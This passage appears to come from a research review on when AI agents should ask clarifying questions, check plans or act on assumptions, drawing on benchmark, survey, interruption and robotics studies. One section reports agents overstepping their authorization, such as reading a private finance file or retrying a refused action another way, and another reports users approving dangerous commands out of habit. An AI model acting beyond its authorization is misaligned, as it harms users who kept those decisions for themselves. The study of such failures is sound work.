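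The bound assumes that no committed action can be undone, which is true of an email to the board but not of a database query that takes seconds to rerun. Read literally, it also implies that an answer is worthless as soon as the agent's first action depends on the missing information. The bound is a reason to expect late answers to be worth less, but measuring how much less requires an experiment.

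### What happens when the answer arrives late

Gulati and colleagues ran that experiment on 84 tasks from LHAW, the benchmark that removes information from complete requests. They gave agents each task in seven ways: with the complete request, with the incomplete request alone, and with the incomplete request plus the missing information 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through. They calculated these percentages from the average number of actions the same model needed with the complete request. The missing information came as a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that information was missing.

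GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted every version three times, and DeepSeek V3.2 did the same for the online-tool tasks only. This made over 6,000 runs in total. The table again shows pass@3.

| Tasks and missing information | Complete request | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools (MCP-Atlas), goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
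| Online tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro), goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Code repair, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Code repair, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany), goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Office work, input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

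The value of an answer about the goal drops most steeply, as the top row shows. An answer that came 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as a complete request, but by 70% it was no better than no answer. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first action or two. One task asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and the user meant CSV, a plain table format. Without an answer, the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. An agent that learned about CSV at 10% used it from the start. When the answer came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

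By contrast, Gulati and colleagues think input information, such as which table holds the customer records, stays useful until about the halfway point. Agents can often find the right table by looking through the database, so getting the answer late should matter less. But the results only weakly support this contrast. At 30% and 50% of the way through the online-tool tasks, an input answer raised pass@3 by only 0.03 over no answer, while a goal answer raised it by 0.10 and 0.04, respectively. The input curve looks flatter mainly because it starts lower. On code repair, goal answers kept most of their value even at 90%.

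The samples are also small. The top row covers 18 combinations of a task and a model, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means agents succeeded on 9 combinations instead of 14. On the office tasks, models rarely succeeded even with the complete request, so timing could make little difference. The experiment best supports the finding that early answers usually help more than late ones. Its evidence that each kind of question has a separate deadline is much weaker.

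Gulati and colleagues' results contradict another claim in their abstract, that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On code repair, learning about a constraint 90% of the way through gave a pass@3 of 0.68, against 0.56 with no answer, and late answers about goals and inputs helped too. On the online-tool tasks, late goal answers made practically no difference. Late input answers did fall below the baseline, at 0.25 against 0.33, but the difference is about two combinations out of 28. An agent that notices the question of returned goods late in the job should therefore usually still ask, especially if it can easily change what it has already made.

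### When models chose to ask

In another 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models decide when to question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and its first question came at 50% on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The instructions warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, which is more encouragement than most users would give.

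Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked about goals early enough. However, these sessions used the office tasks, where the timing of a goal answer had made no clear difference. The early deadline is based mostly on results from the online-tool tasks, so it isn't certain that earlier questions would have helped here.

Asking more often wasn't associated with better results either. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its questions were often more specific, such as whether to use first-quarter data for the fiscal year or the calendar year. But it completed 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether GPT-5.2's questions were a waste of time.

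### What acting without asking costs

The most visible result of asking too little is work based on a wrong guess. Gulati and colleagues estimated this by counting the actions an agent took before it got an answer that didn't appear in runs where it had the complete request. On the office tasks, these actions made up none of the agent's work before the answer when the answer came 10% of the way through, and 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. Over the same range, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9% on the online-tool tasks, and the average number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4 on code repair. These figures are upper limits on waste, because an agent that opens the wrong table may still learn where the right one is.

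Users often have to stop this work themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for interrupting an agent, reported by 65% of developers, was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half had stepped in because the agent changed more than they had asked for.

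An agent can also do something the user never authorized, even if it does no damage. Suppose a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some itself. Even if it deleted only old promotions, the user had kept that decision for themselves. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 test tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Each task specified what counted as finishing and which actions the user hadn't authorized. The agent could take those actions but never needed them to finish.

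GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were each tested on every task, with low and high reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. For example, when a user asked for this quarter's target figure, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Among runs in which the agent completed the task, 19.1% also included an unauthorized action.

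Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software framework, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, because an agent careful enough to ask may also be more careful in other ways. The simulated user always refused unauthorized proposals, which a distracted person might not do. Even 14.0% is high, so one question evidently doesn't settle everything the agent is allowed to do.

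Zhang and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. They built their test tasks from known failures and added pressures that might lead an agent to overstep, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. However, they counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed in advance, and agents may have taken others.

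An agent may have permission to delete files without having been asked to delete any, so software permissions don't solve this problem. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked. Some agents also try another way to get the same result after a user refuses a request, which can feel like overreach if the user objected to the whole idea and not just the specific command.

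### What interruptions cost people

Research on interruptions shows that an agent shouldn't ask questions constantly, even though doing so could prevent most of these problems. It also shows that the timing of a question matters to the user as well as to the agent. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had sixteen students edit documents, summarize videos and search the web. During some tasks, a full-screen window showed a news paragraph, and the student had to choose a headline for it before continuing.

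The researchers had predicted good and bad moments to interrupt by asking 25 other people to watch recordings of the tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Good moments came between steps, such as after a correction to a document, and bad ones came in the middle of a step, such as while the student was typing. Students rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones. They also thought the program showed more respect for their work when it interrupted at a good moment. The timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took.

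Bailey and Konstan (2006) suggest that these gaps are better because finishing one task frees up mental resources before the next one requires them. Part of the effect in the earlier study may have occurred simply because a window that appeared during a video covered the picture. Even so, an agent that knows the user is in the middle of writing an email could reasonably hold its question about returns for a minute.

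The total effect of interruptions is less clear. Mark, Gudith and Klocke, in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), asked 48 people, mostly German students, to play a human resources manager and answer emails. In some rounds, a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes with a question. Not counting time spent on the interruptions, participants finished a set of emails in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 when left alone. When interrupted, they made no more errors but wrote slightly shorter emails.

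Interrupted participants worked faster, but their stress averaged more than 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions. They also reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. It made little difference whether the supervisor asked about human resources or about how many hot dogs to buy for a party. So an agent can't assume that its question is harmless just because it concerns the work the user is already doing. By contrast, a working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), reported that interruptions made tasks take longer but didn't affect stress.

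In both sets of experiments, people had to respond immediately to something that didn't help with their own task. A question from an agent can wait in a chat window, and answering it gets the user a better report. The results therefore probably overstate the burden of a useful question that the user can answer later. They are more relevant to an agent that stops all work and sends an alert every few minutes.

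In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted the agent to pause and check when instructions were ambiguous. The figure was 66% among those who had interrupted agents for misunderstanding a task and 40% among the others. More developers, 65%, wanted a check before the agent changed critical or security-sensitive code. But the survey measured what developers say they want, not how satisfied they were after an agent had asked them something, so it can't show how many questions are too many.

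### When approval becomes a habit

Users can also stop reading what the agent asks. Coding agents often request permission before they run a command or change a file, and most of these requests are harmless. After approving dozens of them, a user may become habituated and approve the next one by reflex.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid software testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most requests with an automatic check. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because their own files weren't at risk. Still, the decline over a session is what one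 would expect from habituation.

In actual use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. People also rejected 39% of the plans it presented, so they don't simply approve everything.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar change over months instead of hours. They studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about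 everything.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also commented less. But better code would have the same effect, because it gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

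People who carefully check an agent's results don't necessarily check the steps that lead to them. Among developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less, though one might hope they would check more.

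*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions without review. Many people do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command without explaining its effect. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" means approving whatever the script contains.

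People learn to approve permission requests without reading them because the right response is nearly always "yes". A clarifying question such as "Fiscal or calendar quarters?" can't be answered with "yes", but none of these studies tested whether people also become careless with questions that require a choice. If an agent instead writes "I'll use April through June, OK?" twenty times a day, people are likely to say "yes" as automatically as they do to permission requests.

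### Several agents sharing one person

The burden grows when one person supervises several agents, because each question may delay the answer to another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, published in October 2026, models this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In every period, it can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also submit a question to the person, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns costs to delays, searches and questions.

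Suppose the agent making the sales report wants to find out from old files which quarter the board uses. Let p be the chance that the files contain the answer, and let α be the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

If the files have a p = 0.6 chance of containing the answer, and a search has an α = 0.5 chance of finding it when it is there, the first search has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 chance of success. If that search fails, the probability that the files contain the answer falls to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, so the second search has a 0.21 chance of success. If that fails too, the third has a 0.14 chance, and at some point another search is no longer worth the time.

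An agent with nothing else to do should search until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask. In one example with fixed values of p and α, it asks immediately if the penalty for submitting a question is low, after one failure if it is 3, and after three failures if it is 8. The agent can keep searching while it waits for a reply and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

Asking sooner can be better when an agent has other useful work to do. If the sales agent can't do anything until it knows the quarter, a quick search may save it from waiting for the user. But if it still has to prepare the layout and check the database connection, it can ask first and do that work while it waits for an answer. Searching for the quarter would delay that work. An agent that asks more often therefore isn't necessarily using the person's time badly.

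With several agents, one might give each question a priority based on how urgent its task is and how likely the agent is to find the answer alone. The person would then answer the question with the highest priority. The study proves that no such agent-by-agent ranking is always optimal, using an example with three tasks:

- Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and has a 75% chance that the answer is in the records.
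- Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can supply its answer.

The person is always available here, and one search shows whether the records contain the answer. The table gives the expected total cost for each question the person could answer first.

| Tasks that need an answer | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | n/a |
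| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. If C is waiting too, it is better to start with B. A's agent will probably solve its problem by searching while the person answers B, so the person can turn to C next. If the person starts with A instead, B and C will probably both still need answers afterwards. A ranking that scores each task separately can't produce both orders, because A and B are the same in both cases.

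Solving the whole problem exactly takes too long when there are many tasks. The study's method instead solves each task and each pair of tasks separately, works out how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and adds up the results. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once before asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

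These savings come partly from comparing the method with simple rules. A policy that planned well for each task but ignored how the tasks delay one another did only about 1% worse than the method on these small sets, though the gap grew to 12% with 48 tasks. In another test, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol carried out purchasing tasks under the different policies. Coordinating their questions helped most when searching was expensive and the person was rarely available. It made no difference when searching was expensive but the person was always available.

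The model assumes agents know the chances of finding an answer and that every answer they get is correct. Agents in the model also can't act on a guess and fix the result later, although that is often the sensible choice for a draft sales report. Real people tend to check on their agents once in a while and answer several questions in one sitting. If a user looks in every hour, an agent might do better to have all its questions ready by then than to send each one as it comes up.

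## Forms of checking: questions, restatements, plans and drafts

An agent can check something with the user in several ways. It could ask "What do you need from the report?", which might take the user a paragraph to answer, or "April through June, OK?", which takes one word. It could also show the user a plan or a first page of figures. These forms reveal different amounts of what the agent has understood, so they catch different mistakes.

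### Seven ways to check the sales report

Suppose the agent mistakenly plans to cover April through June instead of May through July, ignore returned goods, and group sales by product when the board needs them by region. The table lists the forms of checking roughly in order of how much they reveal about the agent's understanding, from least to most.

| Form | What the agent might write | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
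|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What do you need from the report?" | The need for regional figures, if the user mentions the northern office | The quarter and the returns, which the user takes for granted |
| Choice between options | "Fiscal quarter (May–July) or calendar quarter (April–June)?" | The wrong quarter | Returns and grouping |
| Yes/no confirmation | "Do you want April through June?" | The wrong quarter, unless the user says "yes" out of habit | Returns and grouping |
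| Restatement | "You want sales for April through June, by product. Is that right?" | The wrong quarter and the wrong grouping | Returns |
| Stated assumption | "I'm using April through June, by product. Tell me if that's wrong." (The agent starts work.) | The same two mistakes, if the user sees the message in time | Returns, and everything else if the user has left |
| Plan | "I'll add up the gross sales column for April through June, chart it by product and make five slides." | All three mistakes, if the user reads closely | Choices that come up only during the work |
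| Partial result | A finished table of April's sales by product | The wrong quarter and the wrong grouping | Returns, because a gross total looks as plausible as a net one |

The user's effort rises in a different order. The user has to write out an answer to an open question but can answer a choice in one word. A plan takes careful reading, and a partial result also requires the user to know roughly what the figures should look like.

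Of the forms in the table, only an open question lets the user easily raise something the agent has never considered. But it gives the user no hint of what the agent is missing, so the user probably won't think to mention fiscal quarters. A narrower question, such as "What will the board use this for?", works better here. The user can answer it easily, and the agent can work out from the answer that it needs regional figures.

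A question that offers a choice between options shows the user that "quarter" has a second meaning. A yes/no question mentions only one meaning, so if it is the wrong one, the user has to notice and supply the right one. Dingemanse and colleagues found that people who offer a guess leave the other person the least to do, so a yes/no question is still sensible when the agent has a good guess.

A restatement and a stated assumption can contain the same words, but after a restatement the agent waits for an answer before acting. Designers of spoken dialogue systems call the two approaches explicit and implicit confirmation. A system using implicit confirmation mentions its interpretation, carries on and treats silence as acceptance. This is quicker when the system is right, but it depends on the user paying attention.

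A partial result takes the agent more work than a question, but it can bring out preferences that the user couldn't have described beforehand. A user who has no opinion about "grouping" may see at once that a table by product is useless to the board. The agent could also let the user pick between two drafts, one by product and one by region. Neither draft would reveal the problem with returns unless the agent labelled the column "gross sales" or the user compared the total with the company's accounts.

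### Showing what a system has understood

Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives an example of a computer providing too little evidence of how it has interpreted a command. Don wants to copy two files into a directory called "public", but he has forgotten to create the directory. The computer therefore copies the first file into a new *file* called "public", then overwrites it with the second. Because both commands are legal, the computer reports no error and shows only the prompt for the next command each time.

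An agent that queries the wrong months is in the same position. The database returns figures for April through June without an error, so the agent sees no sign of a problem. Brennan concludes that a system should show what it has understood even when it detects no problem, because the user may recognize a mistake that the system can't.

Brennan and Eric Hulteen worked out when to give such evidence by extending Clark and Schaefer's four states of understanding to eight. In the first three, the system isn't listening, is listening, or is receiving input. The other five matter more for an agent that reads text, and the last column applies them to the sales report.

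| State | What the system has done | Brennan's example of a message | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Recognized the input as well formed | "I heard you say Read email messages." | "You asked for the quarterly sales report." |
| Interpreting | Reached an interpretation | "Do you want me to Read email messages?" | "Do you want sales for April through June?" |
| Intending | Chosen a command but not acted | "OK, I'll Read email messages." | "OK, I'll query April through June." |
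| Acting | Started to carry out the command | The system reads the messages aloud | The agent shows figures as they arrive |
| Reporting | Finished the attempt | "That's all." | "Done. These are the totals for April through June." |

Giving a message at every state would be tedious, so Brennan and Hulteen propose that the system report the earliest state at which it gets stuck, and otherwise adjust its messages to the situation. If a command is risky, the system should ask for confirmation before it acts. If it mishears "read" as "delete" and says only that it heard "delete email messages", the user may not be able to interrupt before it deletes them. If it has recently misunderstood the user at some state, it should keep giving evidence about that state until several exchanges have gone well. It can then stop repeating commands and just give the result, such as "You have five new email messages".

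Brennan argues from examples and doesn't measure whether this policy works better than a simpler one. When requests are typed, repeating the user's words reveals little about how the agent understood them. The agent should instead give its evidence at the interpreting state, for example by naming the months it took "quarterly" to mean. It should still adapt to past trouble. If it has twice misunderstood this user's dates, it should confirm dates explicitly, even if the current request seems clear.

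Users also need ways to object. Brennan and Janet Cahn proposed letting them answer "huh?" to get an explanation, "no, I meant" to make a correction and "never mind" to cancel. Users can type all of these to a current language model, but a window with only "Approve" and "Reject" buttons doesn't let them ask for an explanation or make a correction.

### Precise descriptions and well-placed doubts

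*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) measured how much such messages help people catch an AI system's mistakes. The study used recordings in which a person and an AI system solved a puzzle together. The person could see the target pattern and described which piece to place. The AI system could see 24 similar-looking pieces and chose one. When the person said "the pink spiral piece", two pieces might fit the description.

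The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people in the UK, who judged each move from the position of the person giving instructions. They could accept the move, undo it, ask the system to explain or give a more specific instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The system's original message | 79% | 78% |
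| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus expressions of doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus expressions of doubt wherever the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original messages couldn't tell correct moves from wrong ones. The system often repeated the person's vague description, which gave them nothing to check. A precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without making people reject more correct ones. This is good evidence for having an agent write "sales for April through June, before returns" instead of "the quarterly sales report".

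Expressions of doubt helped further when they appeared only on wrong moves, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers had used the right answers to place these doubts, which no real agent could do. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 moves they marked as doubtful were correct. People accepted those correct moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw the description alone.

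Poelitz and colleagues conclude that doubts placed this way can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is weaker than that suggests, because the differences from the description alone weren't statistically significant. Overall, the model's doubts made little difference. The system was right in about 36% of the moves people judged. At that rate, the percentages in the table imply that people would make the right decision about 56% of the time with descriptions alone, 54% with the model's own doubts added, and 67% with perfectly placed doubts.

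The same study found a reason why the models' uncertainty was a poor guide. Vague instructions made the models less certain, as they should. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, and the models tended to settle on one of the similar pieces with nearly the same confidence as before. An agent could easily be just as confident when it misreads "quarter" as a calendar quarter.

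The models also seldom asked for clarification. When the researchers replayed the instructions with images of the puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked 3.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.2% and GPT-5 16.7%. GPT-5 targeted its questions fairly well, asking on 22% of the turns where the recorded system had chosen wrongly and on 11% of those where it had chosen correctly.

Participants judged recordings, so their decisions had no consequences and nobody answered the questions they wanted to ask. The added descriptions were always accurate, but an agent describing its own work may get the description wrong too. For instance, it may write "net sales" above a column of gross figures.

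### What developers tell their models

Developers have written down which of these forms they want their models to use. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists misunderstanding a task among the main risks. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. A human assistant would probably have sorted them into folders.

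The guidance on unclear requests in the document's October 2025 version resembles the calculation of whether to ask or act. Under this guidance, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It should first try to fill the gap from context, files or the web, and ask only if it is still unsure. If a question would be trivial, stating an assumption may be better than asking. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, the assistant should usually make an attempt and tell the user what information would improve it. Where possible, it should ask and start preliminary work at the same time.

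Several examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

- A user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband. The assistant should ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use.
- A user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another one.
- A developer wants code translated into JavaScript and nothing but valid code in reply. The assistant shouldn't ask where the code will run. It can put its assumption in a comment inside the code.
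- A user wants old promotional emails deleted. The assistant should offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover them.

The Valentine's card and the colleges differ mainly in how useful a guess would be. If the agent lists colleges in the wrong Rochester, the user will notice immediately and the agent can quickly replace the list. The sales report falls between the two, since the agent can guess the quarter but the user might not notice a wrong guess.

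OpenAI also distinguishes steps that a request logically requires from steps that go beyond it. The assistant should say when it is taking a required step but needn't wait for approval, and it should ask before doing anything further. For example, an agent preparing a sales report needs to read the finance database, so it can just mention that it is doing so. Emailing the regional managers for missing figures isn't clearly part of the request, so the agent should get the user's agreement first.

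The guidance on questions is only a default, which a user or developer can override, even implicitly. The rules on staying within agreed limits and avoiding irreversible harm are stricter, and users can't override them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later revision, from August 18, 2026, but the announced changes mostly concern other matters, such as relationships with teenage users and how to treat false premises.

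Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets few rules about the form checking should take. It tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should consider the purpose behind the request and the user's unstated standards. It should avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

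This works only if the model recognizes the ambiguity. If it doesn't, OpenAI's preference for stating assumptions offers some protection, because the agent might mention the months anyway and the user could then correct them.

Neither document shows how models behave in practice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow the specification, partly because it usually describes behavior the company expects to achieve up to three months later.

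### Plans and built-in question tools

Some products build a check into how the agent works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a planning mode in which it can read files but changes nothing until the user approves a written plan, which is a form of explicit confirmation. It also has a tool for asking questions, which offers a few prepared answers and lets the user type another. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show a plan at the start of a response and then carry on, so that the user can redirect it along the way. This is closer to implicit confirmation.

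Letting the agent read the data before it plans the sales report helps, because it can then see the separate columns for gross and net sales and put the choice between them in the plan.

A plan can also settle limits that the user hasn't mentioned. OpenAI wants agents to act within an agreed scope, which covers the subgoals they may pursue, the side effects the user will accept and when they must stop and ask. In its example, a user asks for flights, a hotel and transport for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything. Before booking, the assistant lists what it will arrange and asks whether the list is right. The list includes a preference for non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, neither of which the user had specified.

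For the sales report, the scope would include the deadline, the user's other limits, and perhaps a requirement that the agent ask before estimating any missing figures. OpenAI recommends recording such terms in a partly fixed format, with entries for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest finishing time. Software can then enforce some of these terms even if the agent forgets them, but this doesn't protect the user if a limit was wrong from the start.

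Plans are most informative when the user edits them. If the user changes "by product" to "by region", the agent learns what the user wants and that the user read that line. A click on "Approve" establishes much less. Even an edited plan can't cover everything, because partners often leave parts of a plan open until they know more, as Grosz and Kraus's dinner example shows. The agent could list those parts too, for instance by writing that it will decide how to treat late July figures once it has seen how many are missing.

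### Can a menu change what the user wants?

Offering options can shape the user's answer. If the agent asks whether to group sales by product or by customer, the user may pick one of the two even if a report by region would serve the board better. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to choose from the answers on offer, even when an unlisted answer would suit them better. The problem is worse if the user has no firm preference yet. A list of options is unlikely to change their mind about which months the company's quarter covers, because they already know. But if they have never thought about how to group the sales, the list could largely determine their choice.

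OpenAI forbids its models to steer users toward their own agenda, including by selectively leaving things out. This rule doesn't cover an agent that has no agenda and leaves out regions simply because it didn't think of them.

An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but many users would find "How should I group the sales?" harder to answer and might reply "whatever you think". The agent would then choose alone, and the user would have even less influence than with a menu. A better remedy is to ask about the purpose first and build the options from the answer. Once the agent knows about the northern office, it will probably include regions. The agent can also leave room for another answer, as Claude Code's tool does, and explain what each option is good for. A user who hasn't considered the question will get more help from "By region, which would show how each office is doing" than from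 "region" alone.

These measures reduce steering but do not eliminate it. The agent still chooses which questions to ask, and the user may reasonably assume that it has asked about everything important. When a choice is very important or hard to reverse, the agent can show a short draft of each option so the user can compare actual tables instead of labels.

### What an approved plan proves

Another objection is that users approve plans they haven't read. Evidence on permission requests makes this plausible, since people grow used to approving them. Brennan warned in 1998 that a message such as "Overwrite file: public?" helps only if Don doesn't automatically answer "yes". A long plan could make the problem worse, because users may miss the one line about gross sales if it is the ninth of twelve.

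A user who reads the plan can still miss a problem. In the puzzle study, people accepted 57% of wrong moves even when the message described the piece precisely. A plan also can't draw attention to something it leaves out, such as how to treat returned goods.

However, Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they treat a plan differently from a request to run a command. Some may have rejected a plan because they had changed their minds or wanted to add something, so the 39% figure doesn't show how often people catch a misunderstanding.

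The agent can make approval more informative by keeping the plan short and starting with the decisions the user is most likely to dispute. It can turn the most important decision into a question the user can't answer with "yes", such as "Should I report sales before or after returns?" A user who picks "after returns" has at least understood that there was a choice. Doing this for every line would burden the user with constant questions again, so it makes sense only for the few choices that could ruin the report.

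When a user approves a plan, the agent has permission to carry out its steps, but it shouldn't assume that the user agrees with everything the plan implies. If it later finds that returns reduce one region's sales by a third, it should mention this even though the user approved a plan to use gross figures. A line such as "The northern office's sales fall from $900,000 to $600,000 after returns" is much more likely to alert the user to the problem than the word "gross" was.

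## How robots and people check a shared goal

A robot and a person working in the same room can each see much of what the other sees, whereas a user who approves an agent's plan for a sales report has only the agent's words to judge by. The robot can point at a marker and ask "this one?", and the person can shake their head. The robot's movements are also evidence of its goal. If its arm heads for the wrong shelf, the person may notice before it picks anything up.

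A robot's mistakes can do physical damage. If it puts a metal bowl in the microwave, it may start a fire. The person it is helping often has their hands full and is looking at something else. Robots also mishear words and misjudge gestures, errors that an agent reading typed text mostly avoids.

Physical work goes much better when the people doing it can react to each other. In 2004 Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych had one person tell another how to build a Lego model. Builders who worked from recorded instructions made about eight times as many errors as those whose instructor could respond to them.

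### Asking which object the person means

Whitney, Rosen and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, built a robot that hands people things from a table. It combines the person's words with an estimate of where they are pointing and keeps a probability for each object. Their model, FETCH-POMDP, then chooses what to do by weighing these values:

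- picking the right object: +10
- picking the wrong object: −12.5
- pointing at an object and asking "this one?": −6
- waiting: −1

Suppose the person asks for a marker and the robot considers two markers equally likely. Picking the right marker scores 10, picking the wrong one scores −12.5, and asking a question scores −6. Picking one without asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12.5 = −1.25 on average. Asking first is worth 10 − 6 = 4 if the answer shows which marker the person wants, so the robot should ask. Once it is more than about 73% sure of one marker, it should pick that one without asking. If the person answers no, the robot can infer that they want the other marker, because it still takes their original request for a marker into account.

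Sixteen people each asked the robot for an object 54 times. The table held two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. For half the people, identical objects were far apart, so pointing distinguished them easily. For the others, identical objects were side by side and the person stood farther away. Everyone tried three versions of the robot. One never asked questions, one always asked at least once, and one asked when the model recommended it.

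With the objects side by side, selective asking improved accuracy by 11.1% over never asking and was about a second faster than always asking. With the objects far apart, all three versions were over 97% accurate, and selective asking saved 3.3 seconds per request compared with always asking.

Whitney and colleagues found, to their surprise, that when objects were close together, a robot that always asked questions was slightly less accurate than one that asked selectively. Each extra question gave the speech recognizer another chance to fail, and it repeatedly heard "yes" as "hand". The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the explanation is plausible wherever a robot can mishear answers. A robot that never asked sometimes waited for more evidence while the person, who couldn't tell that it was stuck, waited for the robot.

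Six of the sixteen people believed afterward that the robot understood phrases like "to the left of the bowl". It didn't, but it had found the right object by asking questions. A successful question can therefore leave the person with a wrong idea of what the robot understands.

### Wording a request so that a person can act on it

Sometimes the robot knows exactly what has to happen and the person doesn't. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, studied this with a team of robots that assembled IKEA tables and failed about once every two minutes. When something goes wrong, their system works as follows:

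1. It compares the positions of the parts with what the current step requires, and finds the mismatch.
2. It works out what a person could do to fix it, such as handing over a particular table leg.
3. It generates possible sentences and chooses the one that a listener is most likely to interpret correctly.

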